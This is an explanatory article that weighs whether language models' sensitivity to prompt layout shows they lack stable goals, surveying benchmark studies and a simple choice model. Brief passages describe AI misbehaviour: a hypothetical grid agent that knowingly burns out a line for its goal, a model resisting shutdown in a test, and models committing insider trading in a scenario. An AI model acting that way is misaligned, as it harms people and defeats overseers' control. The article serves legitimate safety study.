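# Format brittleness as evidence against coherent goal-directed behavior in language models

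## What is the argument from format brittleness to the absence of goals?

Format brittleness is when a language model's answer or action changes a great deal because of a change only in the layout of its prompt, such as the order of the options or the letters that label them. Some researchers infer that a model with this trait has no stable goal, because an agent that wants something should keep choosing it however the options are presented. The inference matters to AI safety because companies now deploy language models as agents that write code, operate software and make choices on a user's behalf. On this view, if a format-brittle model does harm, it has malfunctioned and is not pursuing an aim of its own.

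### A choice that follows position

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked thirty models to choose between two investments, one paying $20,000 in six months and the other paying a larger sum (from $100,000 to $500,000) in ten years. Most of the prompts also set a deadline. Under a two-year deadline, only the six-month investment can pay out in time, so it is the sensible choice regardless of preference. Each prompt came in two versions, which listed the investments in opposite orders.

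Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, chose whichever investment was listed first. It chose the $20,000 when that came first, but when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the ten-year sum, which could not arrive before the deadline. The model switched investments in this way in all 48 pairs of prompts with a two-year deadline. Averaged over both orders, it chose each investment half the time, which could be mistaken for indecision even though its choice within each order was consistent. Changing the option labels from a and b to x and y, or changing the size of the ten-year sum, made almost no difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that a model whose choice flips in this way "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form".

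The same model was far more consistent on other questions. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year sum 96% of the time, and the order of the options almost never changed its choice. At the two-year deadline, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same investment within every pair, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 98% of pairs. A finding of brittleness therefore applies only to the model and the kind of question tested.

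### Why layout reaches the answer at all

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and repeats the process. The draw is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and this variation is called within-format variance. Between-format variance is the difference between a model's average behavior under one format and under another. Only between-format variance is evidence of format brittleness, and measuring it takes many samples per format.

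A human reader treats "A)" and "A." as the same label, but a language model receives them as different token sequences, which appeared in different contexts in its training data. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) traced part of the effect to the option letters. The models they tested put extra probability on particular letters, such as "A", regardless of the options' content, so moving the content to different letters could change the answer.

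Such a bias was limited in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), where order mostly decided among options that the model already rated highly. The paper used questions with twenty options and compared the model's answer, read directly off the probabilities of the option letters, with its rating of each option alone. When a new order changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was in the model's top three in at least 90% of cases.

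Layout may also affect behavior in a less mechanical way. According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), prompts both specify a task and influence which task the model infers. A question laid out like an exam paper may lead the model to answer as if it were taking an exam.

### Four kinds of prompt change

Discussions of brittleness often run together changes that ought to have quite different effects on an agent with a goal.

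| Change | Example, from the investment choice | What a goal-directed agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Put the ten-year investment first | Ignore it |
| Paraphrase | Ask which investment the model "would select" instead of which it "prefers" | Ignore it, provided the meaning really is the same |
| Instruction content | Add a demand to choose what is best over eight months | Respond if it aims to do as told, or if the instruction carries news about consequences |
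| Payoff | Raise the ten-year sum from $100,000 to $300,000 | Respond if the change alters which option serves its goal |

A payoff is what the system stands to gain or lose from an action, judged by its own supposed goals. Payoffs are therefore hard to manipulate, because dollars in a prompt are a payoff only for a model that cares about the imaginary investor's money. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first found out which outcomes each model ranked high and low. They then gave it a writing task in two versions that differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the text won a competition. They separately tested appeals to try harder, which are instruction content.

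Mandates and incentives can affect a model's behavior differently. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pairs prompts that mandate a result with prompts that merely give the model an incentive to reach it. Across twelve models and 473 pairs, 50 pairs produced a violation only under the mandate and 30 only under the incentive.

Other tests are less careful to change only the format. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, a blog post from the group Aithos, describes 36 variants of a scenario in which a trading agent can rescue its firm through illegal insider trading. The variants changed punctuation, company names, sentence structure or the entire text, and one rewrite also changed a stock's loss from 7% to 8%. Several models' rates of law-breaking varied widely, far more than repeated sampling could explain,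 though the GPT and Claude models refused throughout. Only some of those variants are format changes. The original study of the scenario had varied the pressure on the agent and its chance of getting caught, and an agent with a goal should respond to both.

*In other words*, a short project from the ARENA training programme, sorts its "meaning-preserving" changes into tiers, from typos up to tone and framing. But one change presents the request as hypothetical, which arguably alters the stakes, since nobody loses money in a hypothetical.

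### Goals, coherence and two ways to fail

Behavior is goal-directed if an observer can best predict it by asking what outcome it brings about, and if it adjusts when the way to reach that outcome changes. Both conditions have formal counterparts.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, formalize the first half, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. For a single decision among $n$ options, their measure is

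$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log\tfrac{1}{n}$$

Here $\pi_\beta(d \mid s)$ is the probability that an idealized agent with the supposed goal would make decision $d$ in situation $s$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably that agent picks the better option. The average is taken over the real system's decisions, so the measure gives the advantage of the best goal-based prediction over blind guessing. If cheese may lie to the left or right, a mouse that always runs to it scores 0.69. A mouse that gets there 80% of the time scores 0.19, so imperfect pursuit of a goal still counts. In the investment example, the supposed goal is to get paid before the deadline. At two years, the Qwen model is right exactly half the time and scores zero, while Claude Opus 4.7 scores the full 0.69.

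*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) requires more than good prediction. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently, as a firm changes its prices when customers become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is "optimal" for stopping the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Even Claude's perfect score does not settle whether it meets this standard. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the score to a fixed cutoff, "under ten years, take the short-term option". Their larger investment always paid out at ten years, so at the one- to five-year deadlines where they scored coherence, the cutoff gives the same answers as reasoning about whether the investment would pay out in time. Changing the payout date would distinguish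 the two explanations.

Researchers conceive of goal-directedness in different ways. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. This helps separate unwillingness from inability, but it doesn't cover goals of the model's own. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, a confident claim that a model lacks goals is as hard to justify as a confident claim that it has them.

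Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices, across situations and repetitions, can be attributed to one set of goals. It is separate from goal-directedness, since a model that competently pursued one aim in one conversation and a contrary aim in the next would be goal-directed in each but incoherent overall. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower working test, in which two answers to the same question are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

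Misaligned optimization is the competent pursuit of a goal that developers and users did not intend. A malfunction is a failure that serves no goal of the system, such as a misreading, confusion or noise. From outside they can look identical. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. That is a malfunction. Now imagine a second agent that knows about the line and overloads it anyway, because training left it with the goal of maximizing the power it delivers this hour. The engineers find the same burnt line. (Shah and colleagues themselves draw the boundary at whether the system *knowingly* causes harm, and they count even an "instinctive" learned bias as knowledge, so their "misalignment" is broader than misaligned optimization.)

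### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A stable goal makes a system's behavior follow payoffs.
2. A format change leaves the payoffs alone.
3. The model's behavior changes with the format.
4. So no stable goal drives that behavior.
5. So the model's failures are malfunctions.

Different writers supply different steps of this argument. Rios-Sialer and colleagues move from the third step towards the fourth when they deny that a model whose answers flip is expressing a preference. The Aithos post makes the same move more broadly, asking for "systems that have values at all". Yang (2025) takes the last step in *The Seeds of Scheming*, which studies models that contradict their own earlier answers under pressure from the wording of a question. Yang reads such failures as "lapses of self-control rather than signs of malevolent intent". In *The Hot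 Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) likewise contrast consistent pursuit of a wrong goal with erratic failures that resemble industrial accidents.

Researchers also make the opposite inference, treating stable performance across formats as evidence of goal-directed behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a grid to a goal square, then rotated, reflected and transposed the grid. Performance did not change significantly, and they concluded that task-relevant information was driving the behavior. Yet the same agent still responded to an irrelevant cue, picking up a useless key in 17% of its runs when they placed one in the grid.

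Every step is open to question. The fourth does not follow from the first as worded, because behavior can follow both payoffs and format. The argument needs the stronger premise that a stable goal makes behavior follow *only* payoffs, and few humans would meet that standard. The second step holds for payoffs as the experimenter sees them, but if layout affects which task the model infers, the payoffs as the model understands them may have changed too. The third is an empirical claim that fails for some models and some choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, the preference rankings of OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed much the same whether the options were labeled A and B, 1 and 2, or Red and Blue.

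Conflicting answers also have explanations other than the lack of a stable goal. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent agent can give them if the question has several reasonable readings, or if the agent is indifferent and trivial cues decide its answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats unstable choices as a sign that one model has several preference orderings rather than none. The fifth step may also fail, because a context-bound goal, which steers behavior only in some contexts, could still produce competent harm in those contexts. And a model that does damage by following a prompt's instructions may be neither malfunctioning nor pursuing a goal of its own.

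### Why the answer matters

Shah and colleagues recommend different remedies for mistakes and misalignment. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, staged deployment, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training and, in case training fails, monitoring and access controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Some cases of confusion can be fixed with clearer instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which a model resisted shutdown, and the model stopped resisting once the prompt stated clearly that complying with shutdown took priority over the task.

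Mistaking confusion for a wrong goal does harm, and so does the reverse, though probably not equally. Developers who treat a confused model as an adversary waste effort on surveillance when a clearer prompt or a more capable model would have fixed the problem. If they treat a model with a wrong goal as merely confused, they may clarify the prompt, see the bad behavior stop in their tests, and deploy the model with the goal intact.

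## How strongly does formatting change what current models do?

The third step of the argument, that a model's behavior changes with the format, can be tested by measurement. Most of the measurements are of accuracy on tests rather than the choices models make. In these measurements, formatting has very large effects on some older and smaller models and mostly small effects on recent frontier models, although rearranging an agent's tools can still make it fail badly.

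### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent layouts for a test and searches for those on which a model scores best and worst. It treats a format as a series of fields joined by further characters. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A prompt laid out as "Passage: … || Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE: …" and "ANSWER: …" on separate lines, and option labels can switch from letters to Roman numerals, or from (A) to [A]. The program may change a descriptor's casing but never its wording, so these are strictly format changes.

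Testing every format on every question would cost too much. FormatSpread therefore treats the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. For each format $i$ it counts the questions tried so far, $N_i$, and the correct answers, $S_i$. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every format,

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a prior guess. It then tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates the counts. The draws for a little-tested format scatter widely, so it keeps getting chances, while a format with a long record of poor results soon drops out. Half the budget goes to finding the best format. The other half goes to finding the worst, by picking the lowest draw each time. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

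In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 percentage points between formats. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points. In a search over 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. No format was best for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

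Larger models, instruction tuning and additional worked examples seem to reduce the effect of formatting, but they did not remove it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), sensitivity fell steadily with scale within each model family, was lower in chat models than in their base models, and dropped substantially with one worked example in the prompt.

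### Three reasons a score can fall

A drop in accuracy does not show what went wrong. Suppose a new layout lowers a model's score on the investment question with the two-year deadline. The model may have picked the ten-year investment even though it could tell the money would come too late, which is a changed choice. It may have lost track of the dates and concluded that the money would arrive in time, which is changed competence. Or it may have picked the six-month investment but written its answer in a form the scoring program could not parse, which is an unreadable answer.

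Only a changed choice bears directly on goals. An agent with a stable goal can still fail if the layout makes it harder to work out which action serves that goal, just as a chess player who wants to win will blunder more when reading the position from unfamiliar notation. And if the new format only makes the answer unreadable, the decision may not have changed.

Researchers can often use follow-up tests to tell whether a format change made the answers impossible to parse, interfered with the model's competence, or changed its choice. Reading the answers shows which ones can't be parsed. If the errors disappear when the model has room to reason, the layout was probably interfering with competence. A difference that remains after both checks may be a changed choice.

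It can still be hard to separate a model's choices from its competence. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes asking Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered "A" in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" had between 32% and 44% of the probability, and option A had nearly all the rest. The model evidently had some grasp of the answer as well as a strong bias towards the letter A, but a scorer would record only three errors in those orders.

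### Answers that the scorer misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported brittleness comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions as well as the layout, so the test was broader than FormatSpread's. They scored the answers both with rigid rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

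On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options and ignored what it would have written. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates with this method and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Rules can work well too, if they are good enough. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

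This casts some doubt on the older figures, because Sclar and colleagues also got their main results by ranking the valid answers by probability. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison in which models' written answers were more robust to reordering than their first-token probabilities when the two disagreed. But the FormatSpread prompts contained worked examples, which probably reduce the mismatch by showing the model what form its answer should take. The published spreads don't show how much of the 76 points would remain with better scoring.

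Judge models can also be sensitive to how their instructions are written. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models a pair of equivalent instructions for deciding which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. But ten questions is a tiny sample, and checking an answer against a known solution is easier than comparing the quality of two responses. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge.

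Human reviewers then checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers from the twelve templates were either all correct or all incorrect. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, but only 52% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where a model as small as Gemma-2 probably often guesses.

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign of robustness, but it also means that on more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can still hold steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the interaction between a prompt's phrasing and the particular question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and a single phrasing was rarely best or worst across questions. A steady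 average is therefore weak evidence that a stable goal drives a model, since an agent acts on one case at a time.

Unreadable answers dominate the results of Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*. Mehta put the same questions into five "wrappers", which demanded the answer alone, a JSON object (a standard machine-readable format), labeled fields, labeled fields between markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. The index for model $m$ on task $t$ is

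$$\mathrm{FSI}(m,t) = \max_f A_{m,t,f} - \min_f A_{m,t,f}$$

where $A_{m,t,f}$ is the model's accuracy under wrapper $f$. This is the same quantity as FormatSpread's spread, expressed as a fraction. A companion index replaces accuracy with the share of answers that the scoring program can parse.

Across 140,000 generated answers, the average index was 0.024 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The companion index was 0.003 for the Qwen model and 0.969 for Phi-4, so some wrappers made nearly all of Phi-4's answers unreadable to the program. The JSON wrapper explicitly prohibited markdown, yet Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its responses with a markdown code fence. The program could parse only 2.8% of Phi-4's responses in that wrapper, and the model's recorded accuracy was 0.7%. Random guesses in the right format would have scored far higher, so that accuracy is almost no evidence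 of what Phi-4 knew or chose.

The test conditions may have created some of these failures. Mehta limited every response to 24 tokens, roughly a sentence, even under the wrapper that called for reasoning before the answer. Many such responses would be cut off before the answer. All four models date from 2024, and the most robust was also by far the largest. The wrappers also change more than format, because they alter what the model has to produce. Ignoring a ban on markdown is a failure to follow instructions, which is different from giving a different answer.

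### Formats that interfere with reasoning

Requests for structured output can also make the answers themselves worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic problems. To give credit for correct answers in broken formatting, the scoring program searched the text for the answer when parsing failed, and on the mathematics problems a language model judged whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one.

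Structured output lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models. Across 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method, it significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in four. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when they only had to follow a formatting instruction. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The cause of this difference is unknown because the models' makers do not disclose how they trained them.

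Lee and colleagues found that most of the drop in accuracy in the open-weight models came from the request for a format rather than from unreadable answers. They used software that forces valid syntax by blocking every token that would break the format. This raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was about the same with the software (55.7%) as without it (57.3%). Free-form answers had an accuracy of 61.5%.

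Structured formats most likely lower accuracy by leading models to write out less of their reasoning. The structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones in 71% of cases, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most. When a model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in only two. These models could solve the problems, but many of them did worse when they had to reason and format at the same time. The format changed how well they performed, and there is no sign here that it changed what they were trying to do.

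When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write valid XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. It often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. When it followed the XML instruction without the software, it solved the same problems almost as well as usual, so an observer who took the placeholders for shirking would probably be wrong.

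Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses to formatting requirements depends on its spare capacity, and that newer closed models can lose accuracy too. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, but 49% of its JSON responses had hit the length limit. When the limit was quadrupled, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points although none of its responses hit the limit, so truncation cannot fully explain the losses.

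Formatting may lower even the stronger models' scores on problems near the limit of their ability. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, although this difference could be due to chance. Sonnet may also be affected. When Fan later repeated the most elaborate JSON condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan suspects that a change on the provider's servers caused the drop, since scores in the other conditions stayed stable.

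### Frontier models on familiar ground

Reordering options is a cleaner format change than demanding JSON, and it barely affects strong reasoning models on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with the answer options in their original order and then shuffled. All eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the six larger models, shuffling changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% (GPT-5) to 6.2% (QwQ-32B, an open-weight model) of questions, compared with 25% and 30% for the two small models.

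Much of this may be random variation between runs of the same prompt. Ku also ran each question five times with an identical prompt, and the small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of questions. Even GPT-5 did so on only 93%. After shuffling, the small models' answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, as one would expect from chance. Comparing one run per order cannot separate this randomness from an effect of the order, so the percentages overstate format brittleness.

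However, most strong models scored above 97% on the LSAT, which left them little room to be brittle. *Bits or permutations?* summarizes results in which answers flip more often when accuracy is lower and the model's output is more uncertain. In one study of four commercial models, position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that looks robust on an easy test may therefore be brittle on a harder one. The models Ku tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and newer models are presumably unsure about a different range of questions.

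### Agents and their tools

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions described in its prompt. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) rewrote these descriptions in up to 32 ways while keeping the tasks and the possible results the same. For a tool that sets a thermostat's zone, mode and temperature, one rewrite could list the three inputs in a different order. Another could merge thirteen climate tools into one, with a field for selecting the operation. A third could replace the single call with five, which open a transaction, set each value and commit the result.

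Success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on the model and the version of the tools. Superficial changes caused little of that variation. Reordering the inputs, grouping them or deleting the descriptions left all nine open-weight models close to their original scores. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered success rates by a median of 19 points, and the five-call procedure lowered those of several older models almost to zero. The researchers also tested two closed models in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, and each model's success rate varied by 32 points. Both did worst when the prompt listed a large catalog of tools.

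The changes that reduce success most preserve what the agent can achieve but make it harder to do. The resulting failures are therefore poor evidence about goals and point towards a lack of competence instead. After tools were merged, some Qwen models kept calling the old names. Success rose when the researchers executed these calls as the model had evidently intended, so part of the drop was the agent's equivalent of an unreadable answer. In another version, the agent had to look up the available tools before using them, and Qwen3-4B succeeded 7% of the time. Adding one sentence that explained the procedure, but gave no new reason to complete the task, raised that to 52%.

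Training can repair such weaknesses, but mostly only those it covers. Reinforcement learning on several versions of the tools raised Qwen3-4B's success in the look-up version to 75%, while training on the original tools alone hardly helped. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, found a similar pattern with a larger change of format. They posed the same question as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. The open-weight model GLM4-9B initially solved 12% of items in all four forms. Training on all four raised this share to 20%, but extra multiple-choice training left it largely unchanged.

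Rewording an agent's instructions can affect its performance more than faults in its environment do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most agents recovered well from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, but their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied widely between models and benchmarks. Paraphrasing did less harm in tightly constrained tasks, because an agent that misread an instruction still had only a few valid actions to choose from. The tests did not vary the layout of the documents that agents read, which would be closer to a format change.

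### Measuring a changed choice

Exams and tool tests have right answers, so they mostly measure competence. Changes in a model's choices are easier to isolate when it must decide between defensible options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) puts models in scenarios about nuclear escalation, proliferation and arms control, and randomizes the order of the options on every run. If order had no effect, a model would choose each of five positions 20% of the time. Over 29,580 answers to the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time.

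With so many answers, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Order could still have a larger effect on individual scenarios, because the count measures only an overall preference for some positions. If a new order pushed choices towards the first option in some scenarios and away from it in others, the two effects would partly cancel out. Detecting them requires comparing answers to the same scenario across orders.

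The investment experiment made that comparison, but the Qwen model's tendency to choose whichever option came first may still be partly a failure of competence, because choosing sensibly required recognizing that ten years is longer than two. Questions about a model's expressed values avoid this problem but raise others.

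## Can an agent with stable goals still be sensitive to format?

A language model whose choice really changes with the layout may still have a stable goal. People with settled aims also choose differently when someone reorders a list, and in a simple model of choice, a goal and a bias can both affect the same decision. It is more useful to compare the effect of the layout with the effect of the payoffs, which a changed choice alone does not reveal.

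### A choice with a bias in it

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B. Let $d$ be the payoff difference, which is how much better A serves the agent's goal than B does. Let $b$ be a format bias, a push towards A that comes only from the layout, for instance from A's coming first. A common way to turn these into a probability is to add them and treat the sum as the log-odds of choosing A:

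$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = d + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}$$

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Let $b$ be +1 when A comes first and −1 when B does.

| Payoff difference $d$ | $P(A)$ when A comes first | $P(A)$ when B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

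The agent has the same goal throughout. When A is only slightly better, the order decides which option it usually takes. When A is much better, the order hardly matters. (What counts is the difference between the options, not the gravity of the subject. A choice between two equally good hospitals is a near-tie, however much the patient cares about getting well.)

This agent is a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument, that no stable goal drives the behavior. Its goal stays the same, and raising $d$ makes A more likely under either layout, but its choice still changes with the format.

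Even a complete flip can come from a small bias. A language model's temperature setting controls how random each draw is. Lowering it divides the log-odds by a smaller number, so near zero the model takes whichever option has any advantage. With $d=0.2$ and $b=\pm1$, it would pick the first-listed option every time and look as if it had no preference.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found this pattern in three small, older models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked which of two paint colors would be best for a child's room, using colors of similar quality sorted into four tiers. At temperature zero, every model in every tier chose the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature one, where weaker tendencies become visible, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a significant preference for one color.

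Yin and colleagues explain it with an example like the one above. If one color is worth 5 to the model, the other is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2, then the model always picks the first color at temperature zero. With some randomness, it picks the better color more often overall. They call such a preference fragile and distinguish it from true indifference, where the order merely breaks a tie. When a preference is fragile, the order sometimes leads the model to choose the option it values less, but the loss is small when the options are close in value, as these were by design.

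A single fixed $b$ is an idealization. The same three models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini favored the first-listed option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view freely, but the last-listed option by 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. A bias that varies like this is hard to correct for, but it doesn't indicate a changed goal as long as the payoffs continue to influence the model's choices.

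### Does layout mostly decide close calls?

If layout only adds a slight bias, it should change a model's answer when the options are nearly tied, but not when one is clearly preferred. Recent models mostly behave this way. *Do the Options Read the Model, or Does Their Position?* (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, three classification tasks with the options in every rotation. The model was right 97% to 99% of the time, and rotating the options changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items. The sycophancy study collected 33 answers per item from each of its models, across two option orders. All 33 agreed in 83% of cases, and the first-listed option gained only 2.1 points on average.

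*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, a 2023 paper on an early GPT model, asked the model questions from well-known psychology studies about a thousand times each. More than 99% of the model's answers condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others, whichever option came first. But on a question about a kiss from a movie star, where a language model plausibly has no strong preference, reversing the options flipped a nearly uniform answer, and the model chose the kiss in every run.

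Indifference is the limiting case, where $d$ is zero. According to *Utility Engineering*, models have learned to express indifference through order effects when a question forces them to choose. On this view, a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference between the two options. *Utility Engineering* supports this by comparing predictions of the models' choices with and without averaging over the two orders, and it adds that order effects become rare as models grow. The comparison is good evidence that a model can have preferences despite an order effect. It is weaker evidence that the order effect expresses indifference, because averaging would help just as much if the model had a habit of picking A.

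A strong habit of choosing by position can also hide a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines tests in which models chose between texts written by people and by models, with each pair shown in both orders. A model that always chose the first text would pick the model-written one 50% of the time, whatever it preferred. Order decided a median of 40% of the items in a run, and as many as 84%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders. The 83% may not apply to the other items, because the model may have had no preference on those.

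The largest body of evidence comes from models that act as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 15 models compare other models' answers in over 150,000 evaluations. They repeated some of the comparisons to make sure that position bias was not just random variation. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on their length, as the choice model predicts.

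However, Shi and colleagues' measure of the gap partly depends on the reversals it is meant to explain. They calculated the gap from how often one answer beat the other, counting a verdict that reversed with the order as half a win for each answer. If the judges always reversed their verdicts, the gap would be zero even if one answer were far better. A fair test of the near-tie explanation needs an estimate of $d$ that does not come from these verdicts.

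### When layout changes the situation as the agent sees it

A format change leaves the written payoffs unchanged, as the argument's second step requires, but it can affect how the agent understands its situation or how well it can act on that understanding.

An agent with stable goals can still be sensitive to format if the prompt is ambiguous. A prompt that contains a film review and then a blank line could call for a rating, a summary or another paragraph, and small cues may influence which one a model produces. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared such minimal prompts with prompts that spelled out the task, and concluded that underspecification was a main cause of the sensitivity. Explicit instructions or a few worked examples reduced it. When a model changes its answer because it has inferred a different task, its goals, if it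 has any, have not changed.

The direction of a change can show that a model has reinterpreted its task. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, three small open-weight models judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers varied which of these relations the instructions emphasized and measured whether the answers moved towards it. The models' judgments shifted measurably. But these were changes of wording, and a line break or a different bracket may not work in the same way.

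Ambiguous requests can also bring an agent close to a tie between options. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated requests that models might refuse, using different random seeds and temperatures. Decisions were least stable when it was unclear whether the request was harmful, as with reproducing copyrighted text. In such cases, a model that aims both to help and to avoid harm would have nearly equal reasons to comply and to refuse. The paper measured variation within a format, not between formats, and it presents its weak correlations as suggestions to follow up. Still, a format bias should have the most effect on requests where a model's decision already varies between samples.

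An agent with stable goals can also be sensitive to format because it misperceives its situation. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare different descriptions of a problem to different views of a landscape. Which of two mountains looks taller may depend on where the observer stands, even though their heights stay the same. A hiker who wants to climb the taller one could therefore choose a different mountain from each viewpoint without changing her goal. Something similar may happen when models answer questions that have a right answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes logically equivalent mathematics questions in which models' answers shift towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appears in the question.

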